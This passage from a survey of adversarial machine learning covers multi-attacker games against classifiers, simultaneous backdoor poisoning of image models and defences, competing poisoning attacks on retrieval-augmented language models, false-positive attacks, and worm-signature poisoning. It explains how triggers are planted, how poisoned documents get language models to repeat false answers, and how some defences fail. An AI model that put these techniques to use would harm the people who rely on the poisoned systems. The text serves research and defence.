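Let πⱼ be the share of malicious items that come from attacker j, and let Pⱼ(x'|+) be the probability that an item from attacker j arrives as x'. The probability that a malicious item arrives as x' is then

P(x'|+) = the sum over j of πⱼ × Pⱼ(x'|+).

The defender can put this mixture into the 2004 decision rule in place of P_A(x'|+). Nothing else changes, because the rule does not depend on who sent the item. The defender gives more weight to the terms for attackers who do more harm.

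This works if the classifier stays fixed and no attacker's payoff depends on what the others do. Each attacker's best attack is then the same as it would be without the others, so the defender can work out each Pⱼ separately and add them up.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 messages, of which 600 are legitimate, 300 come from a pharmacy spammer and 100 from a loan spammer.

| Kind of message | Legitimate | Pharmacy spam | Loan spam | Spam per legitimate message |
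|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded with news text | 30 | 210 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Padded with business phrases | 12 | 30 | 80 | 9.2 |
| Neither | 558 | 60 | 10 | 0.1 |

With a false-positive penalty of 10, the provider should block any kind of message in which spam outnumbers legitimate mail by more than 5.5 to 1. It therefore blocks both kinds of padded message, which catches 330 of the 400 spam messages but also blocks 42 legitimate ones. If the provider assumed that all 400 came from the pharmacy spammer, it would expect only 40 spam messages with business phrases, or 3.3 per legitimate one, and would let that kind through. If it assumed that they all came from the loan spammer, it would let the news-padded messages through instead.

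A single spammer who used news text 55% of the time and business phrases 27.5% of the time would produce the same totals, and the best fixed filter would be the same. But if a filter blocked only news text, this spammer could pad all 400 messages with business phrases. Two separate spammers could not do this if each knew how to write only their usual mix. A single attacker with several techniques can choose the shares πⱼ, which are given when the attackers are separate people.

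If a single spammer of unknown type sends all 400 messages, and there is a 75% chance that it is the pharmacy spammer, the filter still catches 330 messages on average. However, the provider can now learn the spammer's type from experience. Once the provider knows that it faces the pharmacy spammer, it should stop blocking messages with business phrases, which it can never do while both spammers are active.

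In *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi treat the attackers as one player. "One or several adversaries" may control the malicious items, but they share a single transformation and utility function. Roussillon and Loiseau keep the attacker types separate.

### The nested Stackelberg game

Attackers who do not affect one another may still differ so much that no single classifier works well against all of them. In *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) describe a game that two of them had developed for this case. Some attackers in the game alter data aggressively and others only mildly.

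The game has two levels. At the lower level, the defender solves a separate Stackelberg game against each type of attacker, which produces one classifier per type. At the upper level, the defender chooses the probability of using each classifier. Every attacker knows these probabilities and responds with their best attack.

Suppose a provider has a lenient filter, trained against small changes, and a strict one, trained against large changes. The table shows the share of messages each filter labels correctly.

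| Filter | Spammers make small changes | Spammers make large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 50% |
| Strict | 80% | 75% |

Mild spammers, who make up 60% of the total, can only make small changes, while aggressive spammers can make small or large ones. Their payoff is the filter's error rate in percentage points, minus 25 if they make large changes. If the provider uses the strict filter with probability q, an aggressive spammer gets 5 + 15q from small changes and 25 − 25q from large ones. An aggressive spammer therefore does better with large changes only if q is below one half.

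The provider labels 77% of messages correctly on average if it always uses the lenient filter, and 80% if it always uses the strict one. If it uses the strict filter just over half the time, aggressive spammers switch to small changes and accuracy rises to almost 87.5%. This works by deterring large changes, so it depends on the spammers knowing the probability of each filter being used and on the provider knowing the spammers' costs.

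With more classifiers and types, the defender needs a computer to find the best probabilities. Let qᵢ be the probability of using classifier i, and pₜ the probability of facing type t. Let aₜⱼ be 1 if type t chooses attack j and 0 otherwise. When classifier i meets attack j, the defender's payoff is Dₜ(i, j) and the attacker's is Rₜ(i, j). The problem is:

maximise the sum over t, i and j of pₜ × qᵢ × aₜⱼ × Dₜ(i, j),

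subject to: the qᵢ add up to 1, each type chooses exactly one attack,

and, for every type t and attack j: 0 ≤ rₜ − the sum over i of qᵢ × Rₜ(i, j) ≤ (1 − aₜⱼ) × M.

Here rₜ is the highest payoff type t can get, and M is a large number. The right-hand side of the last line is 0 for the chosen attack, so that attack must earn exactly rₜ. For every other attack it is M, which allows a lower payoff. Replacing each product qᵢ × aₜⱼ with a new variable turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which only some of the unknowns have to be whole numbers.

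Zhou and colleagues name DOBSS as an efficient method for solving such programs, but the problem is still NP-hard. Ten attacker types with three possible attacks each can respond in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

In tests on synthetic and real data, the nested game gave a more reliable defence against several types of attacker. Zhou and colleagues call the mixture of classifiers "quite effective" and add that its randomness makes the defence harder to attack.

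*Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers* (Quadri, 2024) applies the same kind of game to image classifiers, with a weak and a strong attacker, both using projected gradient descent. The accuracy of one ordinary network fell from 94.24% to 10.24% as the attack became stronger. Retraining on altered images made the networks much more robust but less accurate on unaltered ones, so a defender who is not always under attack has a reason to use both kinds of network. Quadri concludes that the mixed strategy is useful against several adversaries.

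Both games model differences between attackers, but not how one attacker affects another. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attackers act independently, which reduces a game with any number of attackers of m types to m single-attacker games. Mathematically, the defender again faces a single attacker of unknown type.

### When the classifier learns from everyone's attacks

This reduction fails if the defender retrains the classifier on data from all the attackers. Suppose ten spammers send equal amounts of spam, and a word appears in 10% of legitimate messages. If each spammer adds the word to 5% of their messages, a retrained naive Bayes filter gives it log-odds of ln(5/10) = −0.7, so it still helps spam get through. If one spammer starts adding the word to every message, it appears in 14.5% of spam. After the next retraining, its log-odds are +0.4, and it counts against all ten spammers.

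A single owner of all ten campaigns would limit how often they used the word. An independent spammer gets the full benefit of overusing it until the next retraining, while the other nine bear most of the damage. A model that treats the ten spammers as one player may therefore predict less overuse than the provider will see.

Xi's *A Game Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Machine Learning* gives formulas for a game between a defender and m attackers, whether the defender or the attackers move first. The defender chooses a rule h and receives payoff D, and attacker i chooses an attack tᵢ and receives payoff Aᵢ.

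If the defender moves first, attacker i chooses tᵢ to maximise Aᵢ(tᵢ, h). This payoff does not depend on the other attacks, so the defender can predict each attacker's choice separately.

If the defender moves last, as when retraining after an attack, the best rule h_T maximises D(t₁, …, tₘ, h). The attackers foresee this and choose their attacks to maximise

the sum over i of Aᵢ(tᵢ, h_T).

Every attacker's payoff now depends on all the attacks, because they all influence h_T.

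In the example Xi analyses, attackers move their items towards the centre of the normal data, and the defender draws a "defensive wall" around that centre. *Adversarial Clustering* (Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu, 2018) compares the area inside the wall to the fast lane at airport security, with slower checks for everything outside. The wall is small and the attacks are strong when the defender moves first, but if the defender moves last, the wall is larger and the attacks are mild, presumably because the attackers expect a response.

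However, attackers who maximise the sum of their payoffs act as a team. Independent attackers would ignore the harm they do to one another, as in the example of the overused word, so they might attack more strongly than this result implies.

### Several backdoors in one model

Attackers can also unintentionally help one another through the training data. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model give an output the attacker chose. To plant one, an attacker typically adds the trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images and changes their labels to the target class. The trained model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

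In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) point out that a dataset collected from the internet may contain backdoors from several attackers, although researchers had tested defences against only one at a time. They planted seven backdoors in a set of small photographs with ten classes, and six in a set of traffic-sign images with 43 classes. Each backdoor had a different target class, and no image contained more than one trigger. In total, the attacks altered about 8% of the photographs and 10% of the traffic-sign images.

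The table shows how often each trigger made the network output the attacker's class, first as the only backdoor and then with all the backdoors present. The researchers did not use the learned pattern on traffic signs.

| Trigger | Photographs: alone | Photographs: with others | Traffic signs: alone | Traffic signs: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel patch | 92.9% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
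| Single pixel | 67.1% | 35.0% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Random noise | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Dimple pattern | 99.9% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Stripes | 18.9% | 45.4% | 57.0% | 49.4% |
| Learned pattern | 75.6% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Frequency pattern | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The networks learned every backdoor at least partly, and the extra backdoors barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on photographs was 91.8% with all seven backdoors and averaged 91.9% with one at a time. For traffic signs, the figures were 97.1% and 97.6%. A defender who checked only accuracy on ordinary images would hardly notice the difference.

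Testing an attack alone can be misleading. The single-pixel attack on traffic signs succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93.1% of the time alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that the four-pixel patch, which sits in the same corner, made the network sensitive to that corner. They did not test this explanation, and it cannot fully account for the results, because the single-pixel attack became less successful on photographs when the patch was present.

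### Defending against several backdoors

Six existing defences mostly failed against the combined attacks. On traffic signs, the attacks' average success rate was 83.5% with a defence and 89.2% without one. On photographs, it was 61.7% with a defence and 81.1% without one. The paper's abstract gives 84.28% and 64.48% for the defences, but these averages include the undefended network. The defence with the lowest attack success rate on photographs discarded so much data that the network did no better than chance on ordinary images.

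One of the six, Neural Cleanse, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign any image to a given class. It flags a possible backdoor if one class needs a much smaller change than the median class. On traffic signs, it cut the attacks' average success rate to 9.7% when they were used one at a time, but it had no effect when all six attacks were used together. Alex and colleagues explain that when enough classes have backdoors, the median change is small too, so none of them stands out. This explanation fits the photographs, where seven of the ten classes had a backdoor, but it is less convincing for the traffic signs, where only six of 43 did.

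Alex and colleagues propose a new defence, BaDLoss, based on how a network learns each training image. Earlier defences often assumed that networks learn poisoned images unusually fast, or unusually slowly, but either can happen. BaDLoss looks for any unusual pattern, in four steps:

1. Add 250 images known to be clean to the training data.
2. Train a network for 30 passes through the data, recording its loss (a measure of error) on each image after every pass.
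3. For each image, find the 50 clean images with the most similar loss records, and calculate the average distance to them.
4. Discard the 40% of images with the largest average distance, and train a new network on the rest.

| Images | Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average success of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | None | 91.8% | 81.1% |
| Photographs | BaDLoss | 88.4% | 8.0% |
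| Traffic signs | None | 97.1% | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | BaDLoss | 94.8% | 10.3% |

This is a large improvement, but the stripes still succeeded 33.5% of the time on photographs, and the frequency pattern 49.3% of the time on traffic signs. Single attacks on traffic signs succeeded 32.7% of the time on average against BaDLoss, which was worse than Neural Cleanse. A defender who does not know how many attackers there are therefore cannot choose between the two defenses on these results alone.

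BaDLoss also discards a lot of clean data. At most about 10% of the images were poisoned, so at least three quarters of those it discarded were clean. Alex and colleagues warn that it may discard too many images from rare classes, and that an attacker who knows the method could design poisoned images with normal loss records. The attacks in the study did not adapt to the defence or to one another.

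### Rivals for the same target

Attackers can also affect one another when the classifier stays fixed. Suppose two thieves can each get past a bank's filter with a disguise that costs 600, and both want to empty the same account, which contains 1,000. If both attack, each has an even chance of emptying it first. A thief acting alone would gain 400, but one sure to face a rival would lose 100 on average. A bank that analysed the thieves separately would expect both to attack every time.

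The outcome depends on how the thieves relate to each other. Coniglio (2018) lists three ways the followers of one leader may play: one after another, simultaneously as a team, or simultaneously and each for themselves. As a team, the thieves would send only one thief and share the gain. If they move in turn, the first attacks and the second stays away.

If the two thieves decide simultaneously and independently, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one thief attacks and the other does not. In the third, each attacks with probability 80%, because the expected takings are then 1,000 − 0.8 × 500 = 600, the cost of the disguise. The bank also has to predict which equilibrium the thieves will play, which it would not need to do if each attacker had a single best response regardless of the others.

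### Shared knowledge and warnings

Attackers who share what they learn can get around query limits that would stop any one of them. The median dictionary attack on naive Bayes described earlier took 261,000 queries. If a provider allowed each sender 10,000 test messages, a lone spammer could not finish the search, but 27 spammers who pooled their results could. Each would still have to adapt the disguise to their own message, but they would all know which words the filter treats as good.

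Catching one attacker can also change what the others do. Suppose a fraudster gains 10 from a successful attempt and loses 30 if the bank catches it. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 25%. A fraudster who thinks the chance is 20% may raise that estimate to 30% after hearing of a rival's arrest, and give up. In that case, the arrest prevents fraud by both of them.

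The opposite can happen too. If the news reveals that the bank recognises a disguise, other fraudsters may switch to one it does not recognise. The bank might then do better to wait until it has identified everyone who uses the old disguise. In both cases, the value of catching an attacker includes the effect on the others, which the mixture formula leaves out.

### Competing to plant false answers

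*Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is about attackers who compete directly with each other. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant ones to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Attackers can add documents that promote a false answer. During an election, for example, rival parties might try to plant different answers to the same question.

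The study is about which answer a model gives rather than whether a classifier labels an item benign or malicious. It is still relevant to classification because it measures how competition between attackers changes the success of attacks that researchers had developed and tested one at a time.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, PoisonArena, to compare seven attack methods. A method's single-attacker success rate is the share of questions for which it gets its false answer accepted when it attacks alone. Its multi-attacker success rate is the same share when other methods promote different false answers to the same question.

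To measure the second rate, they repeatedly picked a random question and a random group of two to seven methods. Some false answers are easier to believe than others, so they ran each contest with every possible assignment of answers to methods, which meant six runs for a contest between three methods.

They also gave each method i a competitive coefficient θᵢ, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of their contests:

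P(method i beats method j) = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)].

After each contest, the winner's coefficient goes up and the losers' coefficients go down, with larger changes after surprising results. The contests continue until the ranking stops changing.

| Method | Success alone | Success against rivals | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84.2% | 12.3% | 0.11 |
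| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73.8% | 7.6% | −0.23 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% | −0.14 |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4% | 6.2% | −0.35 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 0.8% | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 0.6% | −0.56 |

The white-box version of PoisonedRAG, unlike the black-box version, uses knowledge of the retrieval system's inner workings. GASLITE and the white-box version were almost equally successful when each attacked alone, but by the formula GASLITE should win about 83% of their contests.

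The overall ranking changed little, with only AdvDecoding and the black-box version of PoisonedRAG swapping places. It changed more when the attackers knew the topic of a question but not its exact wording. In that setting, white-box PoisonedRAG was the most successful method when used alone, at 87.4%, but ranked only fourth by competitive coefficient.

The number of rivals also matters. CorpusPoison beat AdvDecoding and both versions of PoisonedRAG in contests between two methods, but its coefficient is lower than all of theirs, a reversal that one number per method cannot capture.

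Much of GASLITE's advantage comes from retrieval. The system passes only a limited number of documents to the language model, so attackers compete for places. Chen and colleagues scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well it got its documents retrieved. White-box PoisonedRAG's score fell from 0.98 to 0.18 when it faced rivals, while GASLITE's stayed above 0.99. GASLITE also won when every method had a guaranteed place for its best document, so its text must also be more persuasive.

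Competition among attackers does not necessarily protect users. With up to four attackers, GASLITE still planted its answer more than 80% of the time. If four attackers each succeeded on only 20% of questions, users could still get false answers to 80% of them.

The attackers in the main experiment did not know about one another. In a further test, one attacker could read the documents a rival had already added. ContentPoison succeeded on about 10% of questions when it and CorpusPoison attacked at the same time, and on none when it went first. When it went second and could read its rival's documents, it succeeded on 40%, slightly more than when it attacked alone.

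Chen and colleagues also tested three defences, of which TrustRAG was the most effective. When each attack ran alone, TrustRAG cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 73.8% to 5.2% and ContentPoison's from 36.0% to 8.1%, but GASLITE's only from 87.2% to 80.4%. When ContentPoison competed against other attacks, however, its success rate was slightly higher with TrustRAG (1.7%) than without it (0.8%). The difference is small, but it may mean that weakening the strongest attackers leaves more room for the others.

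## What a false attack is and how it changes the game

A false attack is a deliberate attempt to make a classifier mark benign data as malicious, for example to get a competitor's newsletter blocked. Most of the attackers discussed so far have instead wanted a classifier to pass something malicious. To make a false attack, an attacker can corrupt the training data, or alter or create items once the classifier is in use.

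### How it differs from other errors and attacks

Many false positives involve no attacker. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) traces those in large computer networks to legitimate work that resembles an attack. An engineer who uses emergency access to repair a service can look like an intruder, and so can a nightly backup that reads large amounts of data.

Defenders can also cause false alarms. In *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), an intrusion detector flagged 28.6% of benign records. After the researchers shrank it by removing 80% of the connections in every layer, it flagged 56.3% on average, and the rate varied greatly between training runs. A sudden increase in false alarms is therefore weak evidence of an attacker.

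Ordinary false positives come from benign data, so a defender can estimate how common they are and set the threshold accordingly. But a false attacker responds to the threshold, so the defender can't use old data to predict how many false positives a new threshold would produce.

The same attacker may attempt both a false attack and evasion, which has the opposite aim. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) gives the example of a forger who removes the traces a camera leaves in a photograph, to hide where it came from, and adds those of another camera, which could incriminate someone else.

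A false attack also differs from a general attempt to make a system useless, in which any kind of error serves the attacker. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, use the term "defamation" for poisoning a malware detector so that it flags a chosen harmless program as malware. Their attacker tries to keep the detector accurate on everything else, because a general loss of accuracy would reveal the poisoning.

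### Where it fits in the standard taxonomy

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, classify attacks by three properties. An attack can influence training or only exploit a finished classifier. It can aim at one particular item or at a broad class of items. Finally, an integrity attack gets harmful items through as false negatives, while an availability attack denies service, usually through false positives. False attacks would normally count as availability attacks, for which Barreno and colleagues give these examples:

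| | Narrow target | Broad target |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Teach a spam filter to block a certain message | Teach it to block much of the normal mail |
| In use | Flood a particular person's inbox | Flood any of several inboxes |

In the bottom row's examples, the attacker sends spam with the victim's address as the sender, so the victim receives the error messages, holiday replies and complaints. These are not false attacks, because the inbox becomes unusable even if the filter labels every message correctly. Barreno and colleagues say that availability attacks on the learning parts of a finished system are uncommon, and suspect that attackers who cannot influence training have easier ways to deny service.

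The term "availability" also fits some false attacks badly. The first version of the taxonomy, in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), defined an availability attack as one that causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes effectively unusable. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) repeats this definition, but then explains availability attacks as ones that filter out benign items.

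The 2006 version includes attacks that make a system unusable for just one person or service, but some false attacks are narrower still. If a filter blocks a single job offer, the applicant is seriously harmed but may still find the filter usable. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe such attacks, which keep specific emails from a victim, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

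NIST's taxonomy would classify the blocked job offer differently. As Vassilev presents it, an availability attack disrupts access to the model, while an integrity violation makes it give incorrect output. The filter runs normally but gives a wrong answer, so the attack is an integrity violation. Because the two taxonomies differ, it is clearer to identify a false attack by the direction of the error.

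### Why someone would want a false positive

One motive is to block a rival. Barreno and colleagues imagine a merchant who wants a security system to treat visits to a competitor's web store as intrusions, and a business owner who wants a competitor's email orders to go to the spam folder.

Another is to discredit someone. A malware warning can damage a developer's reputation even if the program is harmless, and a fraud warning can do the same to a person.

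An attacker may also want to wear out the people who read the alarms. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes flooding a system with data that raises the number of detections, so that analysts waste time correcting them. Suppose analysts can read 100 alarms a day, and a detector normally raises 100, of which five are real. If an attacker adds 400 false alarms and the analysts read a random 100 of the 500, they will find only one of the five real intrusions on average.

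Finally, the attacker may want the defender to loosen the detector or switch it off. A user who keeps losing legitimate mail may disable the spam filter and then see the spammer's advertisements. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers an attacker who makes a detector seem so unreliable that a company replaces it or stops using such detectors. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* also describes the effort wasted when people try to fix a system they distrust while doing its work by hand.

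How readily people respond this way is less certain. *Input-Layer Starvation* hypothesizes that constant false alarms would make operators raise their thresholds, but the study measured only the detector's errors.

These motives require different models. An attacker who wants to block a rival or discredit a person gains from each false positive. One who wants to exhaust analysts or get a detector switched off may gain almost nothing from a single false alarm. The benefit comes later, when real attacks get through, and it depends on the total number of false alarms, so a model that values each item separately leaves it out.

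### Extending the 2004 model

In the 2004 model, nobody alters benign items, and the attacker's utility from a false positive, U_A(+,−), is zero. Suppose instead that this utility is positive and that the attacker can alter a randomly chosen share r of benign items.

Let F(x) be the lowest-cost alteration of a benign item x that makes the initial classifier mark it as malicious. For the benign items the attacker can alter, the best attack is:

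- A(x) = F(x), if the classifier passes x and W(x, F(x)) < U_A(+,−) − U_A(−,−);
- A(x) = x, otherwise.

This is the rule for disguising spam with the direction reversed. Against naive Bayes, the attacker solves the same kind of knapsack problem, but must raise the score instead of lowering it.

The probability that a benign item arrives as x' is no longer P(x'|−). It becomes

P_A(x'|−) = (1 − r) × P(x'|−) + r × the sum of P(x|−) over all x for which A(x) = x'.

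The defender should then mark x' as malicious when

P(+) × P_A(x'|+) / [P(−) × P_A(x'|−)] > [U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)] / [U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)].

If the attacker also creates new benign items, the class shares P(+) and P(−) change too.

Suppose a phrase appears in 90 spam messages and 5 legitimate ones. With a false-positive penalty of 10, the limit for blocking is again 5.5 spam messages to 1 legitimate one. The phrase's ratio is 18 to 1, so the filter blocks all 95 messages, for a total utility of 90 − 50 = 40.

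Now suppose a rival posts the phrase in a forum that emails new posts to its members, so the phrase appears in 20 more legitimate messages. The ratio of spam to legitimate messages containing the phrase falls to 3.6 to 1. If the filter keeps blocking the phrase, its utility is 90 − 250 = −160. If it lets all 115 messages through, its utility is −90 + 25 = −65, so this is now the better choice. A rival who also sends the spam benefits either way, because the filter either blocks the forum's messages or delivers the spam.

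### Earlier results that no longer hold

The 2004 defence takes P(x'|−) from clean training data, so it would misjudge the forum's messages. Dalvi and colleagues found that attacks could reduce false positives, but their tests did not include false attacks. Their classifier might even make false attacks easier. It treats many messages just under the old threshold as suspicious, so an attacker may not have to push a legitimate message all the way over it.

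The forecasting method of Naveiro and colleagues also uses clean data for benign items. To cover false attacks, the defender would have to simulate a second kind of attacker and estimate how often each benign item turns into another.

Roussillon and Loiseau could treat their Bayesian game as zero-sum because attackers had no influence on the losses from false positives. If attackers can alter legitimate payments, those losses depend on the attack, and the formula for the best detection probabilities no longer applies.

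Minimax defences and retraining on simulated attacks account for changes to malicious items only. In the earlier minimax example, scores averaged 1 for legitimate messages and 0 for malicious ones, and attackers could raise a malicious message's score by up to 0.5. If they can also lower a legitimate message's score by 0.5, they can give both classes the same distribution of scores, centred on 0.5, so that no threshold does better than guessing.

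### The threshold trade-off

A defender who worries about false attacks might make the classifier less strict. In a simple model, this makes evasion easier by exactly as much as it makes false attacks harder.

Suppose a linear classifier with continuous features marks an item as malicious when its score exceeds a threshold t. The adversary can change each feature by any amount in either direction, at a constant cost per unit. As in the earlier two-feature example, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. Let c be the cost of moving the score by one unit by changing that feature.

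If a malicious item has score s₊ and a benign item has score s₋, with the threshold between them, the costs are:

Evasion: c × (s₊ − t)

False attack: c × (t − s₋)

Sum: c × (s₊ − s₋)

The threshold cancels out of the sum. With s₊ = 8, s₋ = 2 and c = 1, the costs are as follows.

| Threshold | Cost of evasion | Cost of a false attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

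Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 makes evasion cost 5 instead of 3, but a false attack then costs only 1.

The sum also determines whether the defender can deter both attacks, which is possible only if the two together are worth no more than c × (s₊ − s₋). Suppose evasion is worth 4 to an attacker, and deterring it requires a threshold of at most 4. If a false attack is worth 1.5, deterring it requires a threshold of at least 3.5, so any threshold between 3.5 and 4 deters both. If a false attack is worth 3, deterring it requires a threshold of at least 5, so no threshold deters both.

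To make both attacks more expensive, the defender has to use features that are harder to change or that separate the two items better relative to the cost of changing them. Doubling every weight does not help, because it doubles the difference in scores but halves c.

Tondi and colleagues prove a similar result for a defender who can do more than move a threshold. The defender sees a long sequence of symbols and must decide which of two random sources produced it, using only how often each symbol appears. An attacker can change sequences from the benign source by up to Δ₀ per symbol on average, and those from the malicious source by up to Δ₁.

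The result uses the earth mover's distance between the sources, the smallest average change that turns one distribution of symbols into the other. If the measure of change is a metric, such as the absolute difference between two numbers, and this distance is at most Δ₀ + Δ₁, the defender cannot make both error rates fall exponentially as the sequences get longer. This condition depends only on the sum of the two limits, as in the minimax example, where two shifts of 0.5 closed a gap of 1.

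The possibility of a false attack can also help evaders, even if the attacker never carries one out. In one version of the game, the defender has to keep false positives below a set limit whatever the attacker does to benign sequences. When the measure of change is a metric, the false-negative rate then falls only as fast as it would if the attacker never altered benign sequences but could change malicious ones by Δ₀ + Δ₁.

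### When the trade-off fails

The trade-off does not apply if the attacker cannot alter other people's data. A spammer can rewrite spam but usually cannot edit a competitor's newsletter. The defender can then lower the threshold without exposing the newsletter to a false attack, although ordinary false positives will still increase. However, an attacker who can corrupt the training data may be able to get the newsletter blocked without editing it.

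The costs may also differ by direction. If raising the score costs 2 per unit and lowering it costs 1, the sum in the example is 7 at a threshold of 3 and 9 at a threshold of 5. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) gives some evidence that one direction is harder than the other in detectors for in-car networks. In one test of a decision tree, alterations succeeded on 66.7% of malicious messages and 0% of benign ones, though the 66.7% represents only four missed attacks.

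If cost grows faster than the size of the change, the sum depends on the threshold even when raising and lowering the score by the same amount cost the same. Suppose the cost is the square of the change in score. The two attacks cost 9 each at a threshold of 5, for a total of 18, but 25 and 1 at a threshold of 3, for a total of 26. The formula can also fail for yes-or-no features, which may force an attacker to overshoot the threshold, and for features that cannot change far enough.

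### Hard cases

Suppose someone fills a harmless message with typical spam words so that a filter will block it. This is a false attack because the message is benign and the attacker wants the filter to mark it as malicious. It counts as one even if the attacker wrote the message and nobody else's mail is affected.

It is less obvious whether an alarm is an error when the detector is meant to spot tampering. Rusert considers a website with a classifier that labels posts and a detector that looks for posts altered to fool the classifier. The attacker adds words that trigger the detector, but the classifier still gives the right label and the post keeps its meaning for human readers. The alarm is correct in that someone has tampered with the post, but it is an error if the detector is meant to find posts that get past the classifier. Rusert counts the alarm as an error only if the classifier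 is still correct.

In one of his examples, the post is hate speech and the classifier correctly identifies it. The post is therefore malicious for the classifier but harmless for the detector, because it has not fooled the classifier. This makes it a false attack on the detector only. To apply the definition, one must first specify which classifier is under attack and what it is supposed to detect.

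A real but trivial attack sent as a decoy is not a false attack. Suppose an intruder runs a crude scan of a company's network to keep its analysts busy during a more serious break-in. The alarm about the scan is correct. In the model, this attacker gains when the scan is detected, so U_A(+,+) is positive, whereas it is typically negative for a spammer. A more accurate classifier would not help, but ranking alarms by severity might. MITRE's description of chaff data covers both false attacks and real decoys, because it includes incorrect detections and floods of minor events that a person has to review.

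Barreno and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker sends real intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer, and the security system blocks that computer. The system correctly detects the intrusions but blocks a computer that didn't send them. Whether this is a false attack depends on what the defender is classifying. It is one if the system's task is to decide which computers to block.

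## False attacks on what a detector learns from

Many detectors train on attacks they have captured, and attackers decide what those attacks contain. If attackers include ordinary content, the detector can learn to associate that content with attacks, even when every training label is correct. Researchers first studied this in detail between 2005 and 2010, in worm detectors and spam filters.

### How Polygraph builds a signature

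A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. Firewalls can block a worm once they have its signature, a byte pattern that identifies it, but analysts write signatures too slowly to stop a fast worm. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) presented a system that automatically generates signatures for polymorphic worms, which vary their contents with every copy. Such a worm still needs a few fixed bytes to exploit the software flaw it spreads through.

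Polygraph starts with two pools of network traffic, one suspicious and one innocuous. The suspicious pool might come from decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. Polygraph looks for tokens, which are byte strings that many suspicious items share, and builds three types of signature from them:

- A conjunction signature matches traffic that contains every token common to the suspicious items.
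- A token-subsequence signature also requires the tokens to appear in a certain order.
- A Bayes signature gives each token a score, log [P(token | suspicious) / P(token | innocuous)], and matches traffic whose total score exceeds a threshold.

The Bayes signature works like the naive Bayes spam filter of 2004, except that it ignores tokens more common in innocuous traffic. Polygraph sets the threshold so that false positives in the innocuous pool stay below a chosen limit.

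### Planted tokens

In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song attacked their own system, Polygraph, with worms that carry useless extra tokens. In one version of the attack, every early copy of the worm contains the same 400 extra tokens, so Polygraph's conjunction signature requires all 400. The attacker then leaves one out, and the signature misses every new copy until Polygraph captures one and updates. The attacker then leaves out another. In a model with a million vulnerable computers, the worm infected 330,000 of them before Polygraph had a correct signature, compared with 4,990 without the extra tokens. This attack manipulates the training data to evade detection, and does not make Polygraph block benign traffic.

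Another version, the correlated outlier attack, can cause false positives. The attacker picks tokens that tend to occur together in a small share of innocuous traffic and puts a random selection of them in each copy of the worm.

Suppose 0.5% of innocuous requests contain all ten tokens in a set, the rest contain none of them, and each worm copy contains three. Each token then appears in 30% of worm copies and scores log₁₀(0.3/0.005) = 1.8. Suppose also that the worm's fixed bytes appear in every copy and in one innocuous request in 10,000, so they score 4.

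Worm: 3 × 1.8 + 4 = 9.4

Innocuous request with all ten tokens: 10 × 1.8 = 18

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks these requests. The Bayes signature treats the ten tokens as independent evidence, although they always appear together in the requests. No copy of the worm contains all ten, so a classifier that used combinations of tokens could distinguish the requests from the worm.

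The limit on false positives affects whether the attacker causes false positives or missed worms. If Polygraph's limit is 1% and the legitimate requests the attacker imitates make up 0.5% of traffic, Polygraph can block them. If they make up 5%, it has to raise its threshold until it misses every worm. An attacker who wants false positives should therefore imitate a small group of users.

Newsome and colleagues calculated when this attack would work but did not test it on real traffic. They also proposed a version in which spam contains phrases from job offers, so that a filter trained on the spam might block a real offer.

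### Injected noise

In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues made the worm send a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy exploits nothing, but it goes to the same computer at about the same time, so both end up in the suspicious pool. Polygraph's developers had reported that it could cope with a pool in which 80% of the items were not worms. With carefully designed decoys, a pool in which only 50% were not worms was often enough to defeat it.

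Against the first two types of signature, each decoy shares random bytes with its own worm copy. Polygraph then tends to group each copy with its decoy instead of with other copies, fails to find the worm's fixed bytes, and misses the worm.

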